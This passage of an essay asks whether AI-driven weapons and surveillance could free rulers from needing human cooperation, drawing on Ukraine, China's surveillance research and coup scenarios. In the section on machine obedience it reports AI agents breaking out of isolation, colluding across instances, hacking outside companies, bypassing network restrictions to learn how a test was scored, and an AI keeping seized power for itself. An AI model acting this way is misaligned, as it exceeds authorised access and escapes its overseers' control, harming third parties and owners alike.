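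Even large numbers of drones have not made infantry unnecessary. In 2025, Russia and Ukraine each recruited tens of thousands of soldiers a month, partly because somebody has to occupy trenches and search cellars. Ground robots have carried supplies, evacuated the wounded and taken part in a few assaults, but people have usually controlled them remotely.

Suppressing a population is a different task from fighting an army. An automated rooftop gun with a camera could keep an unarmed crowd out of a square, and it would not have to survive artillery. Arresting one person in a crowd, searching a flat or questioning a suspect takes dexterity and judgement that robots lack, so killing is easier to automate than most police work. This puts people at greater risk if their ruler no longer needs them, because a ruler who still needs workers would have much less use for a force that could only shoot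 them.

Watching people is closer to full automation. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, and it had many more informers. If ten million people each say 15,000 words a day, transcripts of everything they say would come to about 200 billion tokens a day. At 10 cents per million tokens, roughly the price of the cheapest good models in 2025, an AI could read all of it for about $20,000 a day, not counting the cost of recording and transcription.

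The best evidence that such tools work against protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of China by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined government purchasing records with data on local unrest, and found that police bought more facial-recognition technology after protests in their area. Weather affects how many people go out to protest, so they used it to test whether the technology worked. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, for commercial customers as well as the state.

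But the role of cameras may be overstated. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that surveillance in China still depends mainly on people, including informers who may make up about 1 per cent of the population. Facial recognition can identify a protester, but a police officer still has to question or arrest them. The evidence from China therefore suggests that surveillance technology makes each police officer more effective, but does not show that a government could manage without police.

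### Whether the machines would obey

Smith thinks that people should fear those who own the robots, and that AI itself may have no reason to dominate anyone. Events in 2026 give owners reason to worry too. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were probably responsible until about a week after the attack ended.

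Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent had bypassed a network restriction during training to consult an outside chatbot. The company then paused most work that let its most capable models use tools.

In all of these incidents, the agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them rather than revolting, though they used means that nobody had authorised. Several of the tests included instructions to hack something, and the companies were able to stop the agents. But a ruler who relied on such systems would still have reason to be nervous. A security system told to find infiltrators might break into a neighbouring country's networks to look for them and start a conflict that its owner did not want.

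Machines may also fail together. If one human guard in a hundred falls asleep, ninety-nine are still awake, but a single flaw can disable or misdirect a thousand robots at once if they all run copies of the same model. Buying from several companies reduces this danger, but the ruler then has to trust all of them.

The longer an actor relies on automated force, the more reliable the machines must be. Suppose they have a 1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year. Someone planning a coup might accept that risk for one year, but over thirty years the chance of at least one disaster rises to 26 per cent. Automated force may therefore be reliable enough to seize power long before it is reliable enough to depend on for a generation.

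A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make it much easier for AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and they could not easily use people to keep it under control. If its goals differed from theirs, it could keep the power for itself. That risk would deter only plotters who understood it, and the population would lose its leverage whether the plotters or the AI ended up in control. Owners could also lose control without a coup, by gradually delegating more decisions to AI.

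Even when machines obey perfectly, whoever holds their passwords, writes their updates or runs their communications network can redirect them or turn them off. On 24 July 2025, a software failure shut down the Starlink satellite network worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the entire front. The outage was accidental, but it showed how much an army can depend on one private company.

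A ruler could protect himself by dividing control of his robots among several officers. Suppose he gives control to one officer, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the officer is disloyal. If he instead requires any three of five such officers to approve each important order, the chance that enough are disloyal to take over falls to under 1 per cent, provided that they do not conspire. But any three of them can now also block him. He depends on five officers and the engineers who maintain the system instead of on 100,000 soldiers. The general population gains very little, except where those insiders have family outside or fear that the ruler will replace them next.

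### Rivals, saboteurs and rebels with drones

Rival states can keep an actor from becoming secure. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would probably sabotage a competitor's attempt to dominate through AI, by hacking its systems or, if necessary, attacking its data centres. An actor that had automated its army would have to defend those data centres, along with its chip supply and communications, from enemies with machines of their own. In Ukraine, each side learns to jam or shoot down the other's new drones within months, sometimes weeks. Keeping up takes thousands of engineers and soldiers who report what works at the front. Rivalry could therefore keep people useful as long as they adapt better than machines. It also gives every government a reason to automate faster, for fear of losing to one that already has.

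Sabotage from within requires much less. In September 2025, arsonists set fire to two electricity pylons in Berlin and cut the power to about 50,000 homes and businesses, some of them for more than two days. If a state's soldiers and many of its police were robots, it would need electricity to charge them and would have thousands of kilometres of power lines to guard. An elite that lived in a few fortified compounds with their own power would be far harder to hurt. Cheap surveillance that prevents protests would also make sabotage more dangerous, because saboteurs need to stay hidden.

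If autonomous weapons are cheap, rebels can have them too. Smith attributes the power of ordinary people to a weapon that anyone could afford, and a small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars. Rebels in Myanmar used modified commercial drones to help capture towns and army bases in late 2023. They lost this advantage when the army, which had more money, bought large numbers of drones and jamming equipment, much of it from China. By 2025 the army had regained some of the ground.

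AI models that anyone can download might help rebels fly drones in swarms, find weaknesses in software or plan without being overheard, but the models would not supply motors, batteries or explosives. An actor that controlled the factories could produce far more machines than the rebels, though it would have to protect everything it owned while they could choose what to attack. The models would help rebels most if used early, while rebels could still buy parts and humans still guarded the factories.
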